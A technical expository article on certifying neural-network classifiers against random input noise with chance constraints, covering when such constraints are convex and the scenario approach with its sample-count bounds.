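# Chance-constrained optimisation for certifying neural networks against random input noise, and when the problem is convex

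## Random input noise, chance constraints and what a certificate states

A trained neural network is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output. In use, however, its inputs can contain random errors, which make the output random too. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lists data quantisation (the rounding of measured values), preprocessing and background noise as everyday sources of such errors. Anyone who relies on the network therefore needs to know how often its output stays acceptable. Chance-constrained optimisation, a branch of mathematical optimisation, deals with conditions on random quantities that must hold with a stated probability, such as 99.9%, instead of always. For a neural network, the result is a certificate, which is a proved statement that the output is acceptable with at least that probability under a given kind of noise.

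### From class scores to a safety level

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one number for each class. These numbers are the scores, and the network assigns x to the class with the highest one. Let x̄ be a clean input, k its correct class, and X = x̄ + w the same input after random noise w. The margin against a rival class j is

gⱼ(X) = fₖ(X) − fⱼ(X).

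While the margin is positive, class k still beats class j. Once it turns negative, the noise has caused a misclassification.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, work only with margins. Their longer paper, *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, also covers networks that are not classifiers. There an output y has a safety level s(y) = aᵀy + b, where aᵀy is a sum of the entries of y weighted by the entries of the vector a, and b is a constant. The output is safe when s(y) ≥ 0, so the safe outputs form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. For a network that steers a physical system, a = (1, 0) and b = 0.05 require the first of two state variables to end up no lower than −0.05. For a classifier, a has weight 1 on the correct class, −1 on the rival and 0 elsewhere, and b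 is zero, so the safety level is the margin.

Each half-space covers one rival class, and a ten-class problem has nine rivals. The user can either take the smallest of the nine margins as the safety level or certify each margin separately, allowing each a ninth of the acceptable failure probability. The separate certificates together keep the overall failure probability within the acceptable level, because the probability that at least one margin fails is at most the sum of the nine individual failure probabilities.

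### Two robustness levels

How safe is the network as a whole under the noise? Anderson and Sojoudi's longer paper has two answers. The deterministic robustness level r* is the lowest safety level over all possible inputs:

r* = inf s(f(x)), over every x that the noise can produce.

(The infimum, inf, is the minimum, or the limiting value where no minimum exists.) If r* ≥ 0, every possible output is safe. The probabilistic robustness level r̄(ε) depends on a risk level ε, the largest probability of an unsafe output that the user accepts:

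r̄(ε) = the largest r such that P(s(f(X)) ≥ r) ≥ 1 − ε.

The value r̄(ε) is a quantile of the safety level, meaning that the safety level is at least r̄(ε) with probability at least 1 − ε. If r̄(ε) ≥ 0, the output is therefore safe with at least that probability.

The deterministic level r* never exceeds the probabilistic level r̄(ε). Every possible output has a safety level of at least r*, so s(f(X)) ≥ r* holds with probability 1. Since r̄(ε) is the largest level that the output meets with probability at least 1 − ε, it is at least r*. The two levels are equal at ε = 0, and r̄(ε) never decreases as ε grows.

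A toy network with one input x and two classes shows the gap. Its scores are f₁(x) = 2x and f₂(x) = x + 0.1, so at the clean input x̄ = 1 class 1 wins by 2 to 1.1, a margin of 0.9. If the noise added to x̄ is uniform between −1 and 1, the margin x − 0.1 is uniform between −0.1 and 1.9. Its lowest value gives r* = −0.1, so a worst-case analysis rejects the network. But the margin is negative only 5% of the time (0.1/2), and r̄(ε) = −0.1 + 2ε. The network therefore counts as safe for a user who accepts a 10% risk, since r̄(0.1) = 0.1, but not for one who accepts only 1%, since r̄(0.01) = −0.08.

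Replacing the uniform noise with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 makes r* minus infinity, because Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the input can be arbitrarily bad. The network still fails only about 0.13% of the time, and r̄(0.01) is about 0.2.

### Chance constraints and convexity

The condition P(s(f(X)) ≥ r) ≥ 1 − ε is a chance constraint, which requires an inequality involving a random quantity to hold with probability at least 1 − ε. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints in a 1959 article in *Management Science*. In 1965 Miller and Wagner extended them to joint constraints, where several inequalities, such as those on the nine margins of a ten-class classifier, must all hold at once with the stated probability. Engineers and financial analysts have since used chance constraints to plan production under uncertain demand and to choose portfolios. Finding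 r̄(ε) is a small chance-constrained problem in which r is maximised subject to the constraint above.

Convexity largely determines whether a computer can solve such a problem reliably. A set is convex if the line segment joining any two of its points stays inside the set, so a disc is convex and a ring is not. A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with x². A convex problem asks for the minimum of a convex function over a convex set. Maximising a concave function over a convex set is equivalent, because the negative of a concave function is convex.

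In a convex problem, any point that is better than all its neighbours is the best point anywhere, so an algorithm that keeps improving its guess cannot get stuck at a second-rate answer. Many classes of convex problem also have algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with problem size. Nonconvex problems have no such guarantees in general. The search for r* is usually nonconvex, because a network maps the set of possible inputs to a set of outputs that is rarely convex.

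A chance constraint can allow a non-convex set of solutions even when the set allowed by each value of the noise is convex. Suppose θ must lie within distance 1 of a random number that equals 0 or 10 with equal probability, and this must hold with probability at least one half. For each value of the random number, the acceptable θ form an interval, which is convex. The chance constraint allows any θ from −1 to 1 or from 9 to 11, and these two intervals together are not a convex set. The next section gives conditions on the noise and the inequality that guarantee convexity. When these conditions do not hold, the usual approach is to replace the chance constraint with something easier to solve, most often a version based on random samples.

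### What ε and δ mean

Sampling introduces a second source of chance. The user draws N noisy inputs, runs them through the network and computes from the outputs a number r̂, which serves as a lower bound on r̄(ε). Since the samples are random, so is r̂, and an unlucky draw that happens to miss the bad inputs makes it too high. The guarantee therefore has two layers:

P(r̂ ≤ r̄(ε)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability refers to the draw of the samples and the risk level ε sits inside r̄. If r̂ turns out to be zero or more, the user issues the certificate.

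The risk level ε applies to future inputs. Under a true certificate with ε = 0.001, up to one noisy input in a thousand may still give an unsafe output, which means an average of up to a thousand failures per million inputs. The confidence parameter δ limits the chance that the random samples, drawn once before the network goes into service, lead to a false certificate. In their experiments on networks that read handwritten digits, Anderson and Sojoudi set δ to 0.00001. If 100,000 engineers each repeated the procedure with fresh samples, on average no more than one of them would get a bound that is too high. Learning theorists call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. A tiny δ is practical because the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, whereas it grows in proportion to 1/ε.

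δ bounds the probability that a network which fails too often will pass the test. This is different from the probability that a certificate already issued is false. If someone tests only networks that fail too often, few will be certified, but every certificate issued will be false.

The method of Weng and colleagues has no δ because it draws no samples and instead calculates a bound on the failure probability from a known noise distribution. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the failure probability with a sampling technique for rare events, which can be accurate even when the probability is very small. When the technique finds no failure, however, the result is a statistical estimate without a proved bound on its error, so it is not a certificate in the sense used here.

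### What lies outside the certificate

A certificate for one clean input covers only noisy versions of that input, so every other image has to be certified separately. The more serious limits concern the source of the noise.

The sampled guarantee assumes that the samples are independent and identically distributed, and that the noise met in use follows the same distribution. Anderson and Sojoudi call this assumption critical and describe how it can fail. Samples taken close together in time may be correlated. In the extreme case where all N samples share a single noise value, a network that fails on 10% of noise values passes the test 90% of the time, however large N is. The distribution may also drift during sampling, or the noise in the field may differ from the noise in the laboratory. Selecting samples to save effort also violates the assumption. The user does not need a formula for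 the distribution, only the ability to draw samples from it. If the true distribution is one of a known finite list, the method still works with samples from each candidate. If the user knows only the average and spread of the noise, different methods are needed, which a later section covers.

The certificate does not cover adversaries, because an adversary chooses the input instead of drawing it at random and will look for one in the fraction ε where the certificate allows errors. *RoMA* (2021), a method for measuring robustness, starts from the observation that misclassified inputs near a clean one are typically too sparse for direct random sampling to measure their probability with a reasonable number of draws. An attacker with access to the network avoids this difficulty by using its gradients (the rates at which its scores change with each pixel), which point towards the misclassified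 inputs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured both kinds of robustness on 229 trained models. The table shows three of them, which all use the standard ResNet-18 architecture and were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The noise columns give the share of random perturbations that leave the answer correct, counting only images that the network classifies correctly when clean. The attack is PGD, which follows the gradient for 20 steps.

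| Training | Clean accuracy | Uniform noise, radius 0.03 | Uniform noise, radius 0.12 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.05% |
| Against PGD attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 49.46% |

The standard network withstands nearly 98% of small random perturbations but no attacks. Training with random noise improves robustness to noise, with almost no benefit against attacks.

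### Why study random noise at all

Worst-case robustness implies robustness to noise, as r* ≤ r̄(ε) shows, but one reason to settle for the weaker property is that worst-case robustness is often unattainable. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Training one that never errs is almost certainly infeasible, and proving the absence of errors is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it for every network in polynomial time. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the vehicle is safe to deploy, and learning only that the network is "not robust" is little help. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, likewise judge worst-case definitions too strong for practical networks to satisfy. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, add that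 the perturbations of concern often occur naturally, with no adversary present.

Anderson and Sojoudi cite the International Organization for Standardization's guide on safety, according to which absolute safety does not exist and the goal is tolerable risk. Engineers in fields such as aviation model disturbances that have no firm upper limit but are very unlikely to be large. For such disturbances, as in the Gaussian example, r* may carry no information.

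Random noise can also be harmful. Weng and colleagues found that simple random perturbations could raise misclassification to as much as 100% on some networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. That is the highest rate in their range, and the rate depends heavily on the kind and size of noise. In the table above, the standard network's failure rate rises from about 2% to 53% as the radius increases from 0.03 to 0.12.

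For two small digit classifiers, Anderson and Sojoudi report that the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input, averaged over ten images, is about 0.07. With a tolerated risk of ε = 0.001, their method certified all ten images at radius 0.1. Because this radius exceeds the average distance, at least one certified region contains an input that the network misclassifies. An exact worst-case analysis would reject that region, even though the noise causes misclassification less than once in a thousand times.

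A worst-case certificate, where one is available, also covers every noise distribution confined to the same region, with no samples, no δ and no assumption about independence. For certificates, then, Anderson and Sojoudi go a little too far in concluding that "the two settings are disjoint" and need separate methods. For training the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues find that training against attacks generally improves resistance to random noise more than training aimed at noise does, and suggest that the latter may have little practical use. But their noise scores exclude images that the network misclassifies without noise. If those count as failures, the standard network in the table classifies about 93% of images correctly under noise of radius 0.03, and the attack-trained one about 84%. At radius 0.12 the figures are about 45% and 80%, so which network is preferable depends on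 the noise it will meet.

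## When a chance constraint is already convex

A computer can handle a chance constraint directly if the constraint's feasible set is convex and its probability can be computed efficiently. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, call this combination a "rare commodity". For neural networks, certifying a single safety level always gives a convex set, but the probability is hard to compute. Enclosing the outputs in a ball can give a nonconvex set as well as a probability that is hard to compute.

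### One unknown number

Suppose that some r satisfies P(s(f(X)) ≥ r) ≥ 1 − ε, the constraint behind r̄(ε), and take any smaller number r′. Every output with a safety level of at least r also has a safety level of at least r′, so

P(s(f(X)) ≥ r′) ≥ P(s(f(X)) ≥ r) ≥ 1 − ε,

and r′ satisfies the constraint too. The allowed values therefore form a half-line, which runs from minus infinity up to r̄(ε), and a half-line is convex. Since the argument uses no property of f, it holds for every network and every noise distribution.

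In their first paper, Anderson and Sojoudi nevertheless call this problem generally nonconvex. That is true of chance constraints as a class, but this problem is convex, with r as its only variable. Given a program that could evaluate the probability, the user would find r̄(ε) by bisection, starting with an interval that contains it, then repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that still contains it. Twenty tests shrink the interval by a factor of about a million.

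The difficulty lies in evaluating the probability. Under uniform noise, the failure probability is the share of the input region that gives unsafe outputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete. #P is a class of problems of counting solutions, and its hardest members are at least as hard as anything in NP. The proof starts from an older construction that turns a logical formula into a network whose unsafe inputs correspond one-to-one with the assignments satisfying the formula. Counting the unsafe inputs therefore also counts the satisfying assignments, which is a standard #P-complete problem. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the hardness result to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, by noting that a sequence of length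 one reduces to the ordinary case.

The probability is hard to compute in this sense even for a single linear neuron. When its inputs have independent uniform noise, the neuron computes a weighted sum of independent uniform variables. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite Khachiyan's result that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the probability that such a sum stays below a threshold in time polynomial in both the number of inputs and the number of correct digits. Random sampling is consistent with this result, because each further digit takes about a hundred times as many samples. Sampling is still useful because a certificate seldom needs many digits.

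Another option is to bound the probability. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* gives a method for enclosing the distribution function of a network's output between two curves, which both converge to the true function as the resolution increases. The method handles convolutional networks and common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh. Let U(r) be the upper curve for P(s(f(X)) ≤ r). Any r with U(r) ≤ ε satisfies the chance constraint, so the largest such r is a valid lower bound on r̄(ε), and computing it requires no samples and no δ. Given the hardness results, a tight bound must take a lot of computation for some networks.

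### Linear constraints with Gaussian noise

Convexity becomes a real question once the unknown is a vector. Suppose an engineer is still choosing the weights θ of a linear classifier and wants the score θᵀX of a noisy input X to be at least 1 with high probability:

P(θᵀX ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

If X is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the score is Gaussian too, with mean μᵀθ and variance θᵀΣθ. Its standard deviation is the length of the vector Σ^½θ, written ‖Σ^½θ‖. With Φ for the distribution function of the standard Gaussian, it follows that

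P(θᵀX ≥ 1) = Φ((μᵀθ − 1) / ‖Σ^½θ‖).

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both sides of the chance constraint and multiplying by the standard deviation gives

μᵀθ − 1 ≥ k‖Σ^½θ‖, where k = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).

The mean score must exceed the target by k standard deviations. For ε = 0.01, k is about 2.33.

The sign of k determines whether the constraint is convex. When ε ≤ 1/2, k is zero or positive, so the right-hand side is a convex function of θ. The left-hand side is linear, and the θ for which a linear function is at least as large as a convex one form a convex set. This is a second-order cone constraint, and standard software quickly solves problems with many of them. When ε > 1/2, k is negative and the right-hand side becomes concave. For example, if μ = 0, Σ is the identity matrix and ε = 0.69, then k is about −0.5. The constraint becomes −1 ≥ −0.5‖θ‖, or ‖θ‖ ≥ 2, which allows every θ outside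 a disc of radius 2. That set is not convex because it has a hole in the middle. The restriction to ε ≤ 1/2 doesn't matter in practice, since nobody wants to certify a network that may fail more than half the time.

Stanford's lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* derive the same formula and apply it to a portfolio of ten assets with Gaussian returns. Capping the probability of a loss at 5% gives an expected return of 7.51%. Without the cap, the best expected return is 10.66%, but the probability of a loss rises to 20.3%.

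For a trained classifier, θ is fixed, and the formula gives the robustness level as the mean safety level minus k standard deviations. For the toy network under Gaussian noise, r̄(0.01) is 0.9 − 2.33 × 0.3, which is the earlier figure of about 0.2. The formula applies to any network that is affine, meaning linear apart from added constants. Even one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation makes the output non-Gaussian, so the formula no longer applies.

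### Prékopa's theorem

A much more general condition goes back to the Hungarian mathematician András Prékopa. It concerns noise with a log-concave density, which is a density p whose logarithm is a concave function:

p(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ p(x)^λ p(y)^(1−λ), for all x and y and every λ between 0 and 1.

Gaussian densities qualify, as do uniform densities on convex regions. A density with two separate peaks does not, and neither does one with heavy tails, such as Student's t. In 1971 Prékopa, in *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming*, proved an inequality for the probabilities of convex sets, which Prékopa, in *On logarithmic concave measures and functions*, later restated for all log-concave densities. If A and B are convex sets and λA + (1 − λ)B is the set of all weighted averages of a point in A and a point in B, then

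P(λA + (1 − λ)B) ≥ P(A)^λ P(B)^(1−λ).

The theorem about chance constraints follows from this inequality. Let θ be the unknown and ξ the noise. If the pairs (θ, ξ) that satisfy the constraint form a convex set and ξ has a log-concave density, then the set of θ that satisfy the constraint with probability at least 1 − ε is convex for every ε.

To see why, take two allowed values θ₁ and θ₂, and let A and B be the sets of noise values that are acceptable for each. The acceptable pairs of θ and noise form a convex set, so for any λ between 0 and 1, every point of λA + (1 − λ)B is acceptable for the averaged value λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂. By Prékopa's inequality, this set has probability at least P(A)^λ P(B)^(1−λ). Since P(A) and P(B) are both at least 1 − ε, so is this product, and the averaged value is allowed.

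Now apply the theorem to an affine network f(x) = Wx + d whose outputs the user wants to enclose in a ball with centre c and radius ρ. Such a ball is an ε-cover if it contains the random output with probability at least 1 − ε. The unknown is the pair (c, ρ), and the constraint for a given input is

‖Wx + d − c‖ ≤ ρ.

The expression inside the norm is jointly affine in x and c, so its norm is convex, and the triples (x, c, ρ) that satisfy the constraint form a convex set. Under log-concave input noise, the pairs of centre and radius that give ε-covers of an affine network also form a convex set, for any norm and any ε.

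The condition on pairs is the demanding one. Laguel, Van Ackooij and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convexity of Level-sets of Probability Functions*, call it "exceptional" and point out that it fails in many basic situations, including the linear classifier above. With a single weight and a single input, the pairs θ = 2, x = 1 and θ = −2, x = −1 both satisfy θx ≥ 1, but their midpoint θ = 0, x = 0 does not. Prékopa's theorem therefore does not apply to that classifier, and its convexity had to be derived separately, under the condition ε ≤ 1/2. Nemirovski and Shapiro report that Lagoa, Li and Sznaier extended the convexity result for linear constraints to all symmetric log-concave densities, for ε < 1/2. This covers uniform noise in a box, but Khachiyan's result shows that the probability is still hard to compute in that case, so convexity alone does not make a problem tractable.

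### How a nonlinearity breaks convexity

The proof for affine networks works because they map the average of two inputs to the average of their outputs. Nonlinear networks lack this property. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) observe in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, an earlier version of their longer paper, that the chance constraint on an enclosing set is in general nonconvex even when every candidate set is convex. This can happen with a single output.

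Let the output be 0 with probability 0.9, and +1 or −1 with probability 0.05 each. Let ε = 0.06, so that an interval must contain the output with probability at least 0.94. In one dimension a ball is an interval:

| Interval | Centre | Radius | Probability covered | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | Yes |
| [−1, 0] | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | Yes |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | No |

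The centre and radius of the third interval are the averages of those of the first two, so the set of allowed centres and radii is not convex.

A small network with well-behaved noise produces almost exactly this output. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, which is log-concave noise, and write ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0, the most common activation function. For a small positive number η, define

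f(x) = [ReLU(x − 0.9) − ReLU(x − 0.9 − η) − ReLU(−x − 0.9) + ReLU(−x − 0.9 − η)] / η.

Between −0.9 and 0.9, all four ReLUs are zero, and so is the output. To the right of 0.9, the first ReLU raises the output with slope 1/η until it reaches 1 at x = 0.9 + η, where the second ReLU cancels the slope. The other two ReLUs do the same on the left, where the output falls to −1. The output differs from −1, 0 and 1 only on the two ramps, which have a total probability of η. A small enough η therefore brings the output's distribution as close to the three-point distribution as desired.

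Convexity fails well before that limit. The intervals [0, 1] and [−1, 0] each cover exactly 0.95 for any η up to 0.1, because each contains one whole ramp. Their average, [−0.5, 0.5], contains half of each ramp and covers 0.90 + η/2, which is less than 0.94 for every η below 0.08. With η = 0.02, it covers 0.91. Coverage drops because the network does not always map the average of two inputs to the average of their outputs. The input x = 1 gives the output 1, which lies in [0, 1], and the input x = 0.88 gives the output 0, which lies in [−1, 0]. Their average, x = 0.94, gives the output 1, which lies outside [−0.5, 0.5]. An affine network would have given 0.5, which lies inside it.

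The allowed set can still be convex when the network has a nonlinearity. If the output is ReLU(X) with X standard Gaussian, it equals 0 with probability 1/2. For ε < 1/2, an allowed interval must therefore contain 0, and its upper end must be at least Φ⁻¹(1 − ε). These are two linear conditions on the centre and radius, so the allowed set is convex.

When convexity fails, an algorithm can settle on a poor answer. Suppose the lower output value in the three-point example is −1.2 instead of −1, and the user wants the shortest allowed interval. The best choice is [0, 1], with radius 0.5. A search that starts near [−1.2, 0], with radius 0.6, gets stuck there because every slightly different interval with a smaller radius excludes −1.2 or 0. The interval [−1.2, 0] is still a valid ε-cover, since it contains the output with probability 0.95, but it is longer than necessary.

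### Would a smaller risk level help?

In the original three-point example, the constraint is convex for ε < 0.05, because an interval must then contain all three values, and the intervals that do so form a convex set. It is nonconvex for 0.05 ≤ ε < 0.1 and convex again for 0.1 ≤ ε < 0.95, where an interval is allowed exactly when it contains 0. But no single threshold guarantees convexity for all networks. If the outer values have probability q each, the same three intervals break convexity whenever q ≤ ε < 2q, so for any risk level below one half, however small, some network has a nonconvex constraint.

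Mathematicians have found such thresholds for more structured problems. A chance constraint is called eventually convex if it is convex for every sufficiently small ε. Henrion and Strugarek studied constraints of the form ξ ≤ g(θ), where the noise ξ appears only on the left and has independent components. Their criterion requires the density of each component to fall quickly enough in the tail, and how quickly depends on how far g is from being concave. Suppose the components are standard Gaussian and each entry of g is positive with a convex reciprocal. The criterion then requires t² times the density to decrease, which it does once t exceeds √2. Since Φ(√2) is about 0.92, the constraint is convex for every ε below about 0.08. Zhang and Lisser (2026), in *Eventual convexity for separable chance constraints with skewed generalized hyperbolic random variables*, extended the criterion to a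 family of skewed distributions common in finance, some of which have heavy tails.

These results are of little direct use for enclosing a network's outputs, because the random quantity there is f(X). Its density rarely has a usable formula, and its entries are seldom independent because they all depend on the same input. The practical advice of Laguel and colleagues still applies. If ε is too large for the known threshold, the problem may still be convex, but a user should treat a computed solution as possibly only a local optimum and rerun the solver from several starting points.

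### Replacing the constraint

With random samples, the ball must contain the outputs y₁, …, y_N of N noisy inputs. Each constraint ‖yⱼ − c‖ ≤ ρ is convex in c and ρ for every network, because yⱼ is now a fixed vector. A later section gives conditions for more general sets. Sampling gives a larger enclosure, however. In the three-point example, 100 samples include all three values about 99% of the time, and the smallest interval containing them is then [−1, 1], which has twice the necessary radius.

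Another remedy is to bound the network. If a linear function ℓ(x) never exceeds the safety level s(f(x)) on the inputs that can occur, then P(s(f(X)) ≥ r) is at least P(ℓ(X) ≥ r). The user can work with the second probability, which involves only a linear function of the noise. Weng and colleagues use this approach in *PROVEN*. How loose the bound is depends on how far ℓ(x) falls below s(f(x)).

Nemirovski and Shapiro keep the original constraint function and put a convex upper bound on the probability of violating it. Let g(θ, ξ) ≤ 0 be the constraint. For any t > 0,

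P(g(θ, ξ) > 0) ≤ E[max(0, 1 + g(θ, ξ)/t)],

because the quantity inside the expectation E, the average over the noise, is never negative and exceeds 1 whenever the constraint fails. If g is convex in θ for each fixed noise value, the right-hand side is convex in θ too, and requiring it to be at most ε guarantees the chance constraint. With the best choice of t, this becomes a condition on the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. For the ball, g is the distance from the output to the centre minus the radius, which is convex in c and ρ for any network. The smallest interval that meets the condition in the three-point example is again [−1, 1].

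## Replacing the chance constraint by samples

The sampling remedy from the previous section is called the scenario approach. It replaces the chance constraint with N ordinary constraints, one per random sample, and the result is called a scenario problem. A theorem then bounds how often the solution will fail on new samples. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) gave an early explicit bound of this kind, and engineers have since used the approach widely in control.

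### The procedure

Take the network from the first section that steers a physical system with two state variables. Its final state is random, and the user wants a disc that contains this state with probability at least 1 − ε. The unknown θ consists of the disc's centre and radius, which makes p = 3 numbers, and h(θ) stands for the disc itself. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N independent inputs x₁, …, x_N from the noise distribution.
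2. Run the network on each one to get the outputs yⱼ = f(xⱼ).
3. Replace the constraint P(f(X) ∈ h(θ)) ≥ 1 − ε with the N constraints yⱼ ∈ h(θ).
4. Solve the resulting problem, for example by finding the smallest disc that contains all N outputs.

The user needs no access to the network's weights. The solution θ* fits every sample by construction, but it may still fail on new ones. Its violation probability V(θ*) is the probability that a new output falls outside h(θ*). Like the bound r̂ in the first section, V(θ*) is random because it depends on which samples are drawn.

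Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that for a convex scenario problem in p variables

P(V(θ*) > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to p − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. The probability on the left refers to the draw of the samples, so the user needs a right-hand side of at most δ. The sum is a familiar quantity: if a coin lands heads with probability ε, it is the probability of getting fewer than p heads in N tosses. The theorem holds for every noise distribution. It assumes that the problem has exactly one solution, which the user can ensure with a tie-break rule, and that the feasible region has an interior.

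### How many samples

Anderson and Sojoudi use a simpler condition, which is sufficient but not necessary:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p).

It follows from a standard Chernoff bound. When Nε ≥ p, the probability of fewer than p heads is at most exp(−(Nε − p)²/(2Nε)). Since (Nε − p)² is at least Nε(Nε − 2p), this probability is at most exp(−(Nε − 2p)/2), which is at most δ when Nε ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) + 2p.

For the disc they chose ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001. With ln(100,000) ≈ 11.51, the condition gives N ≥ 40 × 14.51 ≈ 580.5, so they drew 581 samples. By the exact formula, 324 are enough, since the sum is about 0.0000103 at N = 323, just above δ, and about 0.0000099 at N = 324. The user can also keep all 581 samples and claim a risk level of about 2.8% instead of 5%. In another example, Anderson and Sojoudi used ε = 0.1 with the same δ and p, for which the simple condition gives 291 samples and the exact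 formula gives 159.

### Why the theorem holds

A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal changes the solution. For the smallest disc, the support constraints come from outputs on its edge, normally two or three of them. Deleting all the other outputs would give the same disc.

A convex problem in p variables never has more than p support constraints. This follows from Helly's theorem: if every p + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in p dimensions share a point, then all the sets share a point. Take the N sets of θ that the samples allow, and add the set B of all θ with a better objective value than the optimum. No point lies in all N + 1 sets, because such a point would be a better solution. By Helly's theorem, some p + 1 of the sets therefore have no point in common. B must be one of them, since the optimum lies in all the others. So p of the sampled constraints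 are enough to rule out any improvement, and removing any other constraint leaves the solution unchanged.

A short counting argument turns this into a guarantee. Pick any p of the samples, solve the problem with those alone, and suppose the solution has a violation probability above ε. Each of the remaining N − p samples then satisfies its constraint with probability below 1 − ε, so all of them do with probability below (1 − ε)^(N−p). There are C(N, p) ways to pick the p samples. The probability that any of these choices gives a bad solution that fits all the other samples is therefore at most

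C(N, p)(1 − ε)^(N−p).

For the disc, this bound reaches δ at N = 563, well above 324. The bound is loose because it treats every bad solution as if its violation probability were only just above ε. A disc fitted to three outputs usually misses far more than 5% of new outputs, so it is much less likely to contain hundreds of further samples than a disc that misses just over 5%.

The exact formula uses the actual distribution of that violation probability. Suppose a problem is fully supported, meaning that it always has exactly p support constraints, and let V_p be the violation probability of a solution computed from p samples. With N samples, exactly one group of p determines the solution. A given group does so if its solution satisfies the other N − p constraints, which has probability E[(1 − V_p)^(N−p)]. Adding up over all the groups gives

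C(N, p) E[(1 − V_p)^(N−p)] = 1, for every N ≥ p.

The only distribution that satisfies all these equations is P(V_p ≤ v) = v^p. The probability that the final solution is bad is then C(N, p) times the integral of (1 − v)^(N−p) · p·v^(p−1) from ε to 1, which equals the sum in the theorem. The theorem therefore holds with equality for fully supported problems, so no smaller bound can hold for all convex problems with p variables. Campi and Garatti show that the probability of a bad solution is no larger for other convex problems.

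The bound can still be very loose for a particular problem. Picallo and Dörfler (2019), in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, minimise a linear function of 30 variables inside a ball whose radius is uniform between 0 and 1. Only the smallest sampled radius matters, so there is one support constraint, but the theorem's bound covers up to 30. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the bound requires 923 samples. The smallest sampled radius is then 0.001 on average, although a radius of 0.05 would meet the chance constraint. Discarding some of the samples, as the next section describes, partly closes this gap.

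### What changes without convexity

The counting argument uses convexity only to limit the number of samples that determine the solution. In a nonconvex problem, that number can be much larger than p. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) shows a problem in the plane where removing any one of the six constraints makes a better point feasible, so all six are support constraints. A convex problem in the plane can have at most two.

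They also give an extreme case, which carries over to network outputs. Suppose the user encloses the sampled outputs in the smallest finite set of points that contains them, instead of a disc. If the output has a continuous distribution, the solution is the set of N sampled outputs. Every sample is then a support constraint, and the next output falls outside the set with probability 1, however large N is.

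This kind of failure can occur even when there is only one unknown. Suppose the output is a single number y, and each choice of the unknown θ gives a candidate set made up of the bands where sin(θy) ≥ 0. For almost any N distinct outputs, some very large θ puts all of them inside the bands. But the bands are then so narrow that a new output falls inside them only about half the time.

*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) lists three reasons why researchers long considered the scenario approach inapplicable to nonconvex problems. There was no useful bound on the number of support constraints, the best solution may be intractable to find, and nonconvexity can make a problem degenerate, meaning that the support constraints alone do not reproduce the solution. For example, if two samples impose the same decisive constraint, removing either one leaves the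 solution unchanged, so neither is a support constraint, but removing both changes the solution.

### Reading the guarantee off the solution

Campi and colleagues deal with all three difficulties by waiting until the problem has been solved. The user then looks for a support sub-sample, a subset of the samples that gives the same solution as the full set. If it has k members, the violation probability is at most

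ε(k) = 1 − [δ / (N·C(N, k))]^(1/(N−k))

with confidence 1 − δ. The proof is the counting argument again, with δ divided equally among the N possible values of k from 0 to N − 1. It needs no convexity, and it also covers suboptimal solutions, provided that they satisfy every sampled constraint and come from a fixed rule. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.000001, a sub-sample of 6 gives a bound of 5.4%, and one of 11 gives 7.7%.

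To find a small sub-sample, the user can remove the samples one at a time, solve the problem again after each removal, and put the sample back only if the solution changes. This takes about N extra solves. The sub-sample may not be the smallest possible, but the bound is valid for any sub-sample, though weaker for a larger one.

Campi and colleagues tested the method on a controller that chooses eight successive inputs for a system with uncertain dynamics. Each input must be a whole number from −5 to 5, which makes the problem nonconvex. The best earlier limit on the number of support constraints was 511, too many for a meaningful guarantee from 1,000 samples. The search left only 3, which gave a bound of 3.9% on the violation probability. In 100 repetitions with fresh samples, the search always left between 3 and 7, and the true violation probability never exceeded the bound.

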